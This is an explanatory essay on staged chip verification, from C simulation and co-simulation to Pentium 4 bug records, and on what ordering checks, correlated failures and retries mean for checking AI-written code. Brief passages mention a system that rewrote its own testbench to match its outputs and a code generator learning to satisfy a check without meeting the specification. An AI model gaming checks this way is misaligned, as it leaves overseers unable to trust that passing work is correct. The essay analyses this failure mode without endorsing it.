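# Staged verification in chip design as a model for checking AI-written code

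## How a chip design is checked before manufacture

Staged verification is the chip industry's practice of putting a design through a sequence of checks before a factory makes it. The early checks are quick and approximate, while later ones take more effort to run or set up but come closer to the behaviour of the real circuit. A design that fails a check goes back to its designers, which limits the time spent running demanding checks on designs that a simpler one could have rejected. This sequence is a verification ladder, and each check is a stage. The same approach could also be used to check AI-written code, which takes little effort to produce but a lot of a person's time to read. How well it carries over depends on what each stage models and what it leaves out.

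### From specification to silicon

A chip begins as a specification, which states what the circuit should do, how it connects to its surroundings, how fast it should run and how much power it may use. The specification can be wrong or incomplete. Designers turn it into a register-transfer level (RTL) description, written in a language such as Verilog, which states the value each register takes at each clock cycle. A register is a small store that holds a value from one cycle to the next. Software then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them, and a further step assigns each gate a position on the silicon. Releasing the finished layout for manufacture is called tape-out. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps and a final one, testing the manufactured chips.

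Some teams start a level higher with high-level synthesis (HLS), in which the designer writes a function in a restricted form of C or C++ and a tool generates the RTL. The designer has to rewrite ordinary C with fixed memory sizes, because a circuit cannot add memory while it runs, and with special number formats and directives about parallel work. Xiao, Lang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shift-Left High-Level Synthesis Verification via Knowledge-Augmented LLM Agent* that this rewriting often changes what the program computes before any hardware exists.

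Engineers can fix an error in RTL by editing the code and rerunning the tests. If the same error reaches silicon, they may be able to work around it in firmware, the low-level software that ships with the chip. Otherwise, the company needs a respin, which means correcting the design, repeating layout, making new masks (the stencils that pattern the silicon) and waiting for the factory again, so the product ships late.

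Chips commonly need a respin, in which the design is revised and manufactured again. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey by Siemens EDA, which sells verification tools, only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version needed no respin. That was down from 14.4% in 2024, and the executive summary does not give a cause for the drop. According to the summary, 320 respondents worked on custom chips, with especially strong participation from processor and AI-accelerator projects, so the 5% figure is a poor guide to simpler chips. The summary also reports that verification takes roughly half of project time.

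### What a check consists of

A small circuit might receive four numbers and return each one's share of the total. Given 2, 3, 5 and 10, it should return 0.1, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.5. The testbench is the program that feeds in the numbers and checks the outputs against an oracle, the reference for what is correct. The oracle may be a stored list of right answers, a second program that computes the shares another way, or a rule such as "the outputs must add up to 1". This rule is easy to apply but weak, because many wrong outputs also add up to 1.

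A check can pass a wrong design (a false acceptance) or fail a correct one (a false rejection). An error that passes every stage and reaches manufacture, or deployment in the case of software, is called an escape.

A checking tool can reject a correct design for a trivial reason. *Vitis HLS Puzzle* (Sarkar, 2023) describes a correct design with a correct testbench that AMD's HLS tool rejected because the testbench had printed the line "Average Error: 0.015153", and the tool treated the word "Error:" as a report of failure. A false rejection like this one wastes an afternoon, but a false acceptance causes no immediate trouble, so people are unlikely to look for it.

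### Checks on the C model

Compilation and lint come first, and neither runs the design. A compiler rejects source text that breaks the rules of the language. A lint tool flags legal code that usually indicates a mistake, such as assigning a 16-bit value to an 8-bit register. Neither checks the circuit's behaviour, so a circuit that divides by the wrong total passes both. Compiling HLS code takes on the order of seconds, according to *Stepping Stones Towards Domain Acceleration Using AI-Driven High-Level Synthesis Design* (Abi-Karam, Zhou and Hao, 2026).

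C simulation compiles the C model together with its testbench and runs the pair as ordinary software. In Vitis HLS, AMD's tool for designing circuits on FPGAs (chips whose wiring the user can reconfigure), the testbench returns 0 if the results are right and a nonzero value if they are wrong (AMD, *Running C Simulation*, 2026). A run takes seconds, according to *OmniSim* (Sarkar and Hao, 2025). C simulation tests the algorithm's arithmetic and logic, but it does not model a clock, limits on queue length, or the circuit's blocks all working at the same time.

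Sarkar and Hao show that those omissions can make C simulation fail. They wrote eleven designs, most of them small, whose blocks run in parallel and pass data through queues, and compared C simulation with a simulation of the generated RTL. C simulation got all eleven wrong. Three crashed, and another printed more than two thousand warnings and returned a sum of 0 where the RTL returned 4,098,600. A worse failure came with no warning. A design with a block that skips a value whenever its queue is full returned 2,051,325 in C simulation and 684,453 in RTL, because C simulation treats every write to a queue as successful. These results don't give a general failure rate for C simulation, since Sarkar and Hao chose designs that expose this weakness and note that designers tend to avoid HLS for such circuits. C simulation computes the right values for designs in which data flow one way and every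 block waits until its queues are ready.

Even simple code can behave differently in simulation and in hardware. AMD's *Deterministic Behavior* (2026) gives the example of a loop that reads from a queue until the queue is empty. In C simulation, all the data are available from the start, so the loop reads everything. In hardware, a one-cycle gap in the arriving data leaves the queue empty for a moment, and the loop ends early.

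The next step, C synthesis, translates the C into RTL. It assigns each operation to a clock cycle and a piece of hardware, and gives a rough estimate of speed. It is almost useless as a check on function, because it accepts any C that the tool can translate, even if the code computes the wrong result. Abi-Karam and colleagues found that language models often write C++ that synthesises but then fails its testbench. They report that synthesis took tens of seconds on average in their benchmark, and that it takes minutes per build in HLS work more broadly.

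### Co-simulation in Vitis

C/RTL co-simulation is the first stage that runs the generated circuit. AMD describes it in three phases:

1. Vitis runs the C simulation and saves every input that the testbench passes to the function under test.
2. A simulator feeds those saved inputs to the RTL, clock cycle by clock cycle, and saves the outputs.
3. Vitis hands the saved outputs back to the same C testbench, which judges them as it judged the outputs of the C function.

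This step models the timing of every register, the actual length of every queue and the blocks running in parallel. It leaves out the delays of physical gates and everything outside the function under test. It also doesn't independently check whether the original C code was correct.

Suppose the specification of the share circuit asks for percentages, but the designer misreads it and writes both the function and the expected answers as fractions. C simulation passes because the function's output of 0.1 matches the expected 0.1. Synthesis then builds a circuit that returns fractions. Co-simulation, the third phase, also passes because it uses the same testbench. Both simulations have accepted a wrong design, and another check would help only if its expected answers came from a different source.

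The method of Xiao, Lang and colleagues reduces the problem a little by running the original C and the rewritten C with paired testbenches and comparing the inputs before the outputs. If the inputs differ, the fault is in a testbench. If the inputs agree but the outputs differ, the fault is in the design. The method treats the original C as correct, so it misses any error already in that code.

Co-simulation can be slow. Abi-Karam and colleagues say it takes minutes to hours, and Sarkar and Hao say a single testbench can take hours or even days, although one of their own toy designs took 66 seconds. Long runs push engineers towards smaller tests. The worked example in the *Vitis™ Hardware Acceleration Tutorials* from Xilinx, now part of AMD, is a circuit that finds the shortest route through a set of cities, and the instructions reduce the problem to five cities before co-simulation because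 the simulator is slow. Co-simulation therefore tests the design more faithfully than the earlier stage, but on less data.

### A queue that is too short

The share circuit, split into two blocks, can show how the two stages diverge. Block A puts each of the four numbers into a queue as it arrives and keeps a running total, which it sends to block B over a second channel after the fourth number. Block B needs the total to compute any share, so it waits for the total before reading the queue.

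In C simulation, block A runs to the end, then block B runs. The queue holds all four numbers without complaint, because Vitis models a queue in software as infinitely long. The same queue inside the hardware has room for two values unless the designer asks for more, as AMD's *C Modeling and RTL Implementation* (2023) explains. Every share comes out right and C simulation passes. With the clock running, the circuit does this:

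| Clock cycle | Block A | Queue | Block B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | writes 2 | 2 | waits for the total |
| 2 | writes 3 | 2, 3 (full) | waits for the total |
| 3 | tries to write 5 and cannot | 2, 3 (full) | waits for the total |
| 4 and after | still cannot write 5 | 2, 3 (full) | waits for the total |

Block A cannot finish the total until the queue has room, and the queue gets no room until block B has the total, so the design deadlocks. Co-simulation detects this, stops, and prints the circular dependency, showing that block A is waiting on a full channel and block B on an empty one. AMD's *Cosim Deadlock Detection* (2023) works through a design with the same structure but ten values, which needs a queue of at least ten places, whereas four are enough here.

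The failure requires the second channel. With the queue alone, block B would read each number as it came, and block A would at worst pause. AMD's *Verification of DATAFLOW and DEPENDENCE* (2022) likewise states that a full queue blocks the producer and that the whole design stalls only in some conditions. The order of reading matters as much as the length of the queue. If one block writes to two queues alternately and another reads from them in the same order, the design is safe with room for one item in each queue, according to Xilinx's *Hardware Acceleration Tutorials*.

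Whether co-simulation finds the fault also depends on the test data. If the designer had cut the list to two numbers to save simulation time, the queue would have held both, block A would have sent the total, and co-simulation would have passed a circuit that locks up on four numbers. A tool cannot always work out a safe queue length by reading the code. *FIFOAdvisor* (2025) argues that when the data determine which writes take place, static analysis is insufficient and the design must be run. But a run only shows how the design behaves on the inputs used. AMD's current manual, *Running C/RTL Co-Simulation* (2026), describes two relevant settings, one that inserts random pauses into data transfers and another that tunes queue lengths automatically.

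### Simulation of the RTL

When designers write RTL by hand without a C model, they first run the design at this stage. The team starts by simulating single blocks, such as a memory controller, with a testbench that supplies hand-written cases and random inputs within the legal range. Coverage metrics record which parts of the design the tests have exercised. They help to find gaps, but Zheng and colleagues note that no single metric can establish that verification is complete. The team then joins the blocks and simulates the whole chip, which exposes a different kind of error, where two blocks each work as their designers intended but use the signals between them in incompatible ways.

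RTL simulation tracks every register at every tick and lets an engineer inspect any signal. It ignores what happens between ticks, and it is too slow to run most real software. *GSIM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) timed the open-source simulator Verilator on a desktop computer as it booted Linux on several processor designs. A simple core designed by an undergraduate ran at about 900,000 cycles per second. XiangShan, an advanced open-source core with some 600 times as many circuit elements, ran at about 900. At those speeds, simulating one second of work by a chip with a 1 GHz clock takes 19 minutes for the simple core and almost 13 days for XiangShan. The paper's own simulator runs XiangShan about seven times as fast, which still takes almost two days. *TurboFuzz* (2025) gives tens of thousands of cycles per second as a typical speed for RTL simulation.

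### Formal verification

Formal verification uses proof instead of trial inputs. An engineer states a property, such as that two devices never drive the same wire at once, and a solver either proves that no legal sequence of inputs can break it or returns a sequence that does. An adder for 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which is too many to simulate, but a solver can cover them all by analyzing the adder's logic.

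Equivalence checking proves that two designs behave identically. Teams use it after synthesis to confirm that the netlist still matches the RTL. Like co-simulation, it doesn't detect errors in the reference design, so a netlist that matches incorrect RTL still passes.

A proof shows that a model of the design has the stated property under the stated assumptions, but it doesn't cover requirements that nobody wrote down. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (Rahman, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes two practical limits. Realistic software is hard to model, and the number of possible register states doubles with each additional bit of storage. Formal tools therefore have no fixed speed in cycles per second. Their run time depends on the property and on how much of the circuit it involves. In practice, they work best on single subsystems with sharply defined rules.

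### Gates, emulators and the first chip

Gate-level simulation runs the netlist with a delay for each gate. It can expose a signal that arrives just after the clock tick at which it was needed, which RTL simulation cannot represent. Chen and colleagues explain that simulators at this level typically handle every signal change as a separate event, which is flexible but generally slower than evaluating the circuit once per tick. Teams therefore keep gate-level runs too short to include long stretches of real software.

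Emulators and FPGA prototypes let engineers run software on a chip design before manufacture. Both load the RTL into reconfigurable or special-purpose hardware, so that the design runs as a circuit. In 2026, Rahman and colleagues put both at megahertz speeds for large chips, depending on the size of the design and how much of it engineers want to watch. At one megahertz, a billion cycles take about 17 minutes, so a team can boot an operating system and leave it running. Capacity has kept pace with the largest chips. Ganpati, Tamura and Young (2026) claim up to 48 billion gates in *Broadening the Adoption of Hardware-Assisted Verification with Next Generation Emulation Appliance*, a presentation by the vendor Cadence. Prototypes give a poor view of internal signals, while emulators give a better one but are very expensive. Neither reproduces the delays, heat or electrical leakage of the final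 silicon.

Long runs need a checking method that can keep pace with the design. *DiffTest-H* (2025) describes one for processors. The design runs on an emulator or FPGA while a reference model runs the same program on an ordinary computer, and the framework compares the two instruction by instruction. The reference model is developed separately, so it need not repeat a misreading by the processor's designers, which is an advantage over the shared Vitis testbench.

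Emulation runs a large design perhaps a thousand times faster than software simulation, so checks do not get steadily slower from one stage to the next. However, the machine is expensive, and preparing the design for it takes work. Zheng and colleagues describe verification as running through the whole design flow, in which a late discovery can send the team back to an early step.

The last stage tests first silicon, the first chips manufactured, and so includes every physical effect. Rahman and colleagues observe that some effects become visible only at this stage or in the field. A chip running at 1 GHz completes a billion cycles in one second, which makes faults easier to provoke. They are harder to locate, however, because engineers can no longer look at any signal, only at the pins and whatever test circuitry the designers built in. A design error found at this stage is called an escape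 because the earlier stages missed it.

### The nearest counterparts in software

Software teams have similar steps, and the table pairs the two sets by purpose. The pairing is a hypothesis that would hold if the paired steps caught similar errors at similar relative cost. The last column lists a difference that could make each pairing wrong.

| Chip stage | Nearest software step | Difference that may matter |
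|---|---|---|
| Compilation and lint | Type check: confirm that each operation receives the kind of data it expects | Small; neither runs the code |
| C simulation | Unit test: run one function on chosen inputs | A unit test runs the code that will ship, C simulation only a model of the circuit |
| Co-simulation and whole-chip RTL simulation | Integration test: run several parts together | Software often has no earlier model whose results the test can reuse |
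| Emulation or FPGA prototype | Staging: run the full system on a copy of the live one, without real users | A live service meets users and data that no specification describes |
| First silicon | Gradual release: give the new version to a small share of users first | An operator can often withdraw a release in minutes; a chip may need a respin |

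## Theory: what ordering checks by cost can and cannot do

A verification ladder saves resources by rejecting candidates early. The savings depend on the resources each check uses and how many candidates it rejects. A team can measure both, then use a short calculation to find the order that uses the fewest resources, for programs as well as for circuits. Working out how many of the accepted candidates are wrong is harder, and the order of the checks has little effect on that number.

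### The cheapest order

Every candidate goes through the first check, at a cost of c<sub>1</sub>. A share p<sub>1</sub> passes and goes on to the second check, which costs c<sub>2</sub>, and so on. If the checks are independent, meaning that passing one does not change the chance of passing another, the average cost per candidate is

c<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub> + p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>c<sub>3</sub> + …

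To find the cheapest order, take two neighbouring checks, i and j, and swap them. The checks before the pair cost the same as they did. So do the checks after it, because a candidate reaches them only by passing both i and j, and the probability of that is p<sub>i</sub>p<sub>j</sub> in either order. Only the cost of the pair itself changes. For a candidate that gets that far, running i first costs c<sub>i</sub> + p<sub>i</sub>c<sub>j</sub> on average, and running j first costs c<sub>j</sub> + p<sub>j</sub>c<sub>i</sub>. The first sum is smaller when

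c<sub>i</sub> / (1 − p<sub>i</sub>) < c<sub>j</sub> / (1 − p<sub>j</sub>).

Here 1 − p is the probability that a check rejects a candidate, so each side is a check's average cost per rejection. Swapping two adjacent checks lowers the total cost if the first has the higher cost per rejection. The total is therefore lowest when the checks run in increasing order of cost divided by rejection probability.

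Suppose check A takes 1 minute and rejects 40% of candidates, while check B takes 60 minutes and rejects 50%. Dividing time by rejection rate gives 2.5 minutes per rejection for A and 120 for B, so A should go first. Running A first takes an average of 1 + 0.6 × 60 = 37 minutes per candidate, while running B first takes 60 + 0.5 × 1 = 60.5 minutes.

A slower check should sometimes run before a faster one. If a one-minute check rejects only 1% of candidates, its ratio of time to rejection rate is 100. A ten-minute check that rejects half of them has a ratio of 20, so it should run first. This order saves little time, averaging 10.5 minutes per candidate instead of 10.9. Engineers also can't always choose the order. For example, an HLS team must run C synthesis before co-simulation, which needs the RTL that synthesis produces.

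The rule comes from factory inspection. Grieshop (1972), in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*, credits the cost formula to Price, who published it in 1959 for independent tests on manufactured items. Price's method calculates the cost of every possible order and picks the lowest. For ten tests, that means comparing 3,628,800 orders. Mitten then proved that sorting by the ratio gives the same answer.

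Independence starts to matter once there are three checks. Suppose a team adds a third check that takes 2 minutes and rejects exactly the same 40% of candidates as A. Its ratio is 5, so the rule puts it between A and B. But it rejects nothing there, because A has already removed everything it could catch. The average time per candidate is 38.2 minutes with the new check between A and B, 37.6 with it last and 37 without it. To decide where a check belongs, a team therefore has to measure its rejection rate on the candidates that reach it.

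### What the order leaves unchanged

The ladder accepts a finished candidate if it passes every check, so the order of the checks doesn't change which candidates are accepted. In the example, 30% of candidates pass both A and B whichever runs first. This holds even if the checks aren't independent, as long as each one gives the same result for a candidate whenever it runs. If both checks would pass a program with a security flaw, the ladder accepts that program in either order.

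In eight hours of machine time, a team can run about 13 candidates through the ladder with A first and about 8 with B first. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is the same in either order, so a team that uses all the saved time to check more candidates will accept more wrong programs as well as more correct ones. To lower that share, it has to use some of the saved time on a better check or a better generator.

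### Sending failures back for a rewrite

When a program written by a language model fails, developers usually return the error report to the model, which writes a new version. *Faver* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a loop for hardware. A language model writes RTL from a specification. It also restates the specification in functional terms and uses that version to write a reference model in Python and a set of test inputs. A simulator compares the RTL with the reference model, and the system sends the language model a report that classes any mismatch as a functional, timing or boundary error. After five failures in a row, the system stops and outputs one of the earlier designs at random.

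The simplest way to model such a loop is to treat each rewrite as an independent attempt that starts again at the first check. If 30% of attempts pass both A and B, one accepted program takes 3.3 attempts on average. Checking then takes 123 minutes per accepted program with A first and 202 with B first, so the ordering rule still holds.

In another model, a candidate can retake a failed check and keep its earlier passes. Grieshop describes a version that Miller developed while designing basic training for the US Army, where recruits could repeat each subject a limited number of times. The ratio then becomes the expected cost of all the attempts at a subject, divided by the probability of failing every attempt. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, by Sampath Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, similarly extends the model to manufactured items that a factory reworks after a failed test.

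Miller assumed that the chance of passing one subject did not depend on the order of the subjects, and that recruits never had to repeat a subject they had passed. Code does not behave like this, because a change that fixes a deadlock may break arithmetic that had already passed C simulation. A rewritten program therefore has to go through the early checks again. Fast early checks keep this repetition quick, which is another reason to have them.

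When a language model rewrites code after a failed check, the order of the checks can also affect the final program. The model may make a different edit after a compiler error than after a failed co-simulation, and later edits build on that one. The argument that order doesn't change the result applies only to finished candidates.

False rejections also become more harmful. Mu and colleagues treat feedback as valuable if the check rejects wrong designs at a higher rate than correct ones, which is a weak requirement. Suppose 90% of attempts are correct, and the check rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it rejects 80 wrong programs and 45 correct ones, so 36% of the failure reports sent to the model for repair are about correct programs.

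Feedback can also weaken the check. Mu and colleagues criticise an earlier system for repeatedly rewriting its testbench in response to the RTL's outputs. The testbench grew too similar to the design, so it passed more wrong designs. The generator may also learn to satisfy the check without meeting the specification, which is a separate problem from the statistical ones considered here.

### Errors that every stage misses

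If each of two stages misses 10% of errors, multiplying the rates gives the correct escape rate of 1% only if the second stage misses 10% of the errors that the first one missed. With the share circuit that returned fractions instead of percentages, co-simulation was certain to miss what C simulation had missed, because the two shared a testbench. If two stages miss exactly the same errors, 10% of errors escape.

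Comparing with a separately written reference model should be safer. Engineers have tested that intuition on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. The method was expensive and was used mostly in safety-critical work. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again now that language models have made extra versions cheap.

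In the best-known test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone, from a specification that an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

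Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the million tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together. One from Irvine shared more than 300 failures with each of two from Virginia.

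Some of the shared mistakes were errors of geometry or numerical analysis. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases at limited precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

The experiment used one small problem, and the longest program had 1,004 lines, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere. Knight and Leveson also counted any test on which two programs failed, even if their wrong outputs differed, and comparing the outputs would have exposed some of those failures. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper concluded that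 redundant versions may still help, but less than they would if their failures were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why failures should coincide even if programmers never communicate: some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the fraction of all programs people might write for the task that would fail on input x. The probability that a random program fails on a random input is the average of θ. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)<sup>2</sup>, so the probability that both fail on a random input is the average of θ<sup>2</sup>. If failures were independent, this probability would be the square of the average of θ. It exceeds that by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

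Assuming that programs fail independently can greatly underestimate how often they fail together. Suppose that on 1% of inputs half of all programs fail, and on the rest none do. A single program then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.25%, a hundred times higher. Eckhardt and Lee used a less extreme, illustrative distribution with an average failure probability of 2 in 10,000. A majority vote needed 17 versions to bring its failure probability below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent. On inputs where more than half of all programs fail, adding versions makes the majority vote more likely to fail.

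Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing an assumption of independence is impossible at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

### Choosing checks that miss different errors

The same mathematics covers several checks on one program. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) replaces hard inputs with faults that are hard to find. Each checking method has its own probability of missing each fault. Running one method twice leaves at least as many faults as multiplication predicts. It leaves more if some faults are harder for the method than others, because the faults that survive the first run tend to be the ones it is bad at finding. Two different methods can leave fewer faults than multiplication predicts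 if their miss probabilities have a negative covariance, meaning that the faults that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with data from railway signalling. Students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. One group read the code (the analysis included 27 of them), and another group of 36 ran tests. In the second program, readers missed 44% of the faults on average and testers missed 49%. But the two groups missed different faults. One fault was missed by 94% of testers and 15% of readers, and another by 28% of testers and 78% of readers.

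| Checks applied to the second program | Faults expected to remain |
|---|---|
| Reading twice | 25.3% |
| Testing twice | 32.9% |
| Reading once and testing once, by multiplying miss rates | 21.7% |
| Reading once and testing once, fault by fault | 17.9% |

In the first program, the two methods tended slightly to miss the same faults, so multiplying their miss rates gave a figure that was a little too optimistic (19.4% against 19.9%). No student used both methods, so the combined figures assume that, for any given fault, one method's chance of missing it does not depend on the other's result. The figures also count faults, which is a poor measure of their consequences. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a method can find many minor faults and still improve reliability very little.

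Repeated checks by language models show a similar pattern. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared a single verdict with the majority of nine, drawing judges at random from a pool of eight models. On a set of mathematics problems, the majority did slightly worse, accepting 53% of wrong answers compared with 51% for a single verdict, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. On graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single verdict did.

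Conditional rates matter in the same way when a system passes hard cases to a stronger model. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) tested a cascade on 1,319 arithmetic word problems. A small model, GPT-6 Luna, answered first, and a second call to the same model rated its confidence in the answer. If the rating was too low, the larger GPT-6.1 Sol answered instead. Unlike in a verification ladder, a rejection sends the question onward instead of ending the sequence, but the second stage still receives only the questions selected by the first.

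The larger model was right on 97.88% of all the questions. The predicted accuracy of the whole cascade was 98.92%, assuming that the larger model would do equally well on the questions that the first stage rejected. It was right on only 94.12% of those, so the cascade scored 97.95% and made nearly twice as many errors as predicted. The cascade still matched the larger model's overall accuracy at less than half the cost.

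### Retrying until something passes

A language model can write another program in minutes, so a developer may let it keep trying until one passes the check. Suppose the check passes every correct program and 20% of wrong ones. Suppose also that half of the tasks are easy, with 60% of attempts correct, and half are hard, with 5% correct.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
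| Attempts that are correct | 60% | 5% | 32.5% |
| Attempts that pass the check | 68% | 24% | 46% |
| Wrong among accepted programs, with one try | 12% | 79% | 29% |
| Wrong among accepted programs, with retries until one passes | 12% | 79% | 45% |

Retrying increases the share of accepted programs that come from hard tasks, but it does not change the error rate for either kind of task. With a single try, most hard tasks end with no accepted program, and about three-quarters of the accepted programs come from easy tasks. With unlimited retries, every task eventually yields a program that passes, so half of the accepted programs come from hard tasks, and most of those are wrong.

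With one try per task, 100 tasks produce 32.5 correct programs and 13.5 wrong ones, and 54 tasks end with no program. With unlimited retries, they produce about 54.5 correct programs and 45.5 wrong ones. Whether the extra correct programs are worth the extra wrong ones depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If one wrong program cancels the value of one correct program, the net gain is 19 with one try, 22 with up to two, 20.6 with up to three and 9 with no limit. The best policy in this example is to give up after the second failure.

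Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, reach the same conclusion in general terms. Trying again cannot lower the probability that the check accepts a wrong program, so accuracy has a limit no matter how much computing is used. When their experiments penalized false acceptances, the best number of attempts was often below ten. They also conclude that a weak model with unlimited retries cannot match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one.

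Iyengar gives the exact formula for one task. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct, t the probability that the check accepts a correct program and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt passes with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the system makes N attempts and picks at random among those accepted, it delivers a correct program with probability

(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>).

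The first factor is the share of accepted programs that are correct. It does not depend on N, and for the hard tasks above it is 0.05 / 0.24, or about 21%. The second factor is the chance that at least one program passes, which approaches 1 as N grows.

Mu and colleagues use only the first factor to model Faver. In their model, a design is correct with probability x, the check accepts correct designs at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, and the system succeeds with probability xa / (xa + (1 − x)b). This is higher than x whenever a exceeds b, so they conclude that any check better than chance helps. The formula is right for the accepted designs on a single task, but misleading when tasks differ in difficulty. With the example's average x of 32.5%, it gives a success rate of 71%, while the actual rate with unlimited retries is 55%.

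The formula also leaves out Faver's fallback after five failures. In the example, every attempt that fails the check is wrong, so the fallback always delivers a wrong program. This would happen on about a quarter of the hard tasks, and the overall success rate would fall to 52%. A system that returned nothing after the fifth failure would deliver as many correct programs and fewer wrong ones.

Differences in difficulty also limit how often retries produce a correct answer. Iyengar reports that a small language model, Llama-3-8B, solved an average of 27% of 128 mathematics problems per attempt. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Switching to another model helped less than it might have, because the two models that Iyengar compared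 tended to fail on the same problems.

Retries help when a check wrongly rejects good work. Iyengar examined an AI agent that repaired bugs in open-source software, with a language model judging each repair. With one attempt per bug, applying the judge cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct repairs and the agent could not try again. The best policy was to ignore the judge with one attempt, use a lenient threshold with two attempts, and use a stricter one with four or more. This scoring treats a wrong repair as no worse than no repair, so it favours accepting more repairs than a security team would want to.

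A check's false acceptance rate depends on which model wrote the code, so a team cannot measure it once and rely on it for every generator. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, using a larger test suite to find wrong programs that the original tests had passed. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, a much stronger model that wrote fewer wrong programs. Stroebl and colleagues had also found that tests accept a larger share of the wrong programs from more accurate models. A likely reason is that a stronger model's remaining mistakes are in unusual cases that a short test suite does not cover.

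## Records from chip projects: which stage found which bugs

A team needs a record of every bug and the check that found it to measure how many errors each stage catches. Chip companies keep such records but seldom publish them. The most detailed public account is of Intel's Pentium 4, a personal computer processor that went on sale in November 2000. In *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* (2001), Bentley counts the logic bugs that engineers filed before tape-out and names the methods that found them. He managed that work, according to the announcement of his *CAV 2005 Invited Talk* (2005). For recent projects, the main source is an industry survey, which covers many more chips in much less detail.

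### Bugs in the Pentium 4

The Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors and more than a million lines of RTL. Ten people planned the checking at the start, and Intel hired about 60 more in 1997 and 1998, most of them new graduates. By tape-out in December 1999, engineers had filed 7,855 logic bugs. The validation team found almost 5,000 of them.

| Method that found the bug | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
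| Simulation of one cluster | 3,411 | 43% |
| Simulation of the full chip | 2,398 | 31% |
| Code inspection | 1,554 | 20% |
| Formal verification, equivalence checking and minor categories | 492 | 6% |

A cluster is a group of related units, such as all the units that carry out calculations. Intel divided the chip into six clusters and built a test environment for each, with extra code that imitated the neighbouring clusters. These environments took a lot of work and had many bugs of their own, which the total of 7,855 leaves out. But they let engineers begin testing a cluster long before a working model of the full chip existed. Engineers could also create exact situations inside a cluster, which is very hard to do from outside because the processor splits each program instruction into smaller steps and reorders them.

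Intel required each change to pass its cluster-level tests before it entered the full-chip model. This rule kept one team's broken code from holding up everyone else and kept easily found errors out of the slowest simulation. Each new build of the full-chip model then had to pass a short set of tests before most engineers could use it. According to Bentley, this short set caught most of the major failures between units that the cluster tests could not detect.

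The bug counts partly reflect this rule. Cluster simulation came first, so its total may include bugs that full-chip simulation could also have caught, and the larger total does not make it the better check. The rule also means that most of the 2,398 bugs found by full-chip simulation were in code that had already passed at cluster level. Some of these bugs would have been invisible in a single cluster, while the cluster tests could have caught others but missed them. Bentley does not separate the two groups. He also does not give the hours or machine time spent on each method, so the figures cannot show whether Intel ran its checks in the most efficient order.

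The full-chip model ran at 3 to 5 clock cycles per second on the Pentium III machines that Intel used for most of the work. At that speed, one machine would take between six and eleven years to simulate one second of a 1 GHz processor. Intel used several thousand computers and kept them busy more than 90% of the time. By tape-out they had simulated 2.384 × 10<sup>11</sup> cycles of all kinds, which a 1 GHz processor gets through in about four minutes. (Bentley says two minutes, apparently a slip.)

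The simulator ran at 3 cycles per second, and this slowness also affected what engineers tested. Intel wrote a new suite of more than 12,000 tests for the full chip, but engineers found that the tests covered less than 10% of the paths through the microcode (the small built-in programs that carry out complex instructions). To save time, the test writers had set up memory to avoid slow events such as page faults, which occur when a program asks for memory that is not ready for use. After the team changed the tests to include these events, it found several bugs in logic that no test had reached.

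By tape-out, the tests had covered almost 90% of about 2.5 million conditions inside single units, but only 75% of more than 250,000 conditions involving several units.

To save power, Intel's Pentium 4 switches off the clock in idle parts of the chip, under about 350 different conditions. Engineers ran the same tests with this feature on and off and compared the two runs cycle by cycle. Any difference revealed an error, so this check needed no separate source of right answers. It would have missed an error present in both runs, so it could only supplement the other checks. The small team that worked on power saving filed more than 200 bugs in all.

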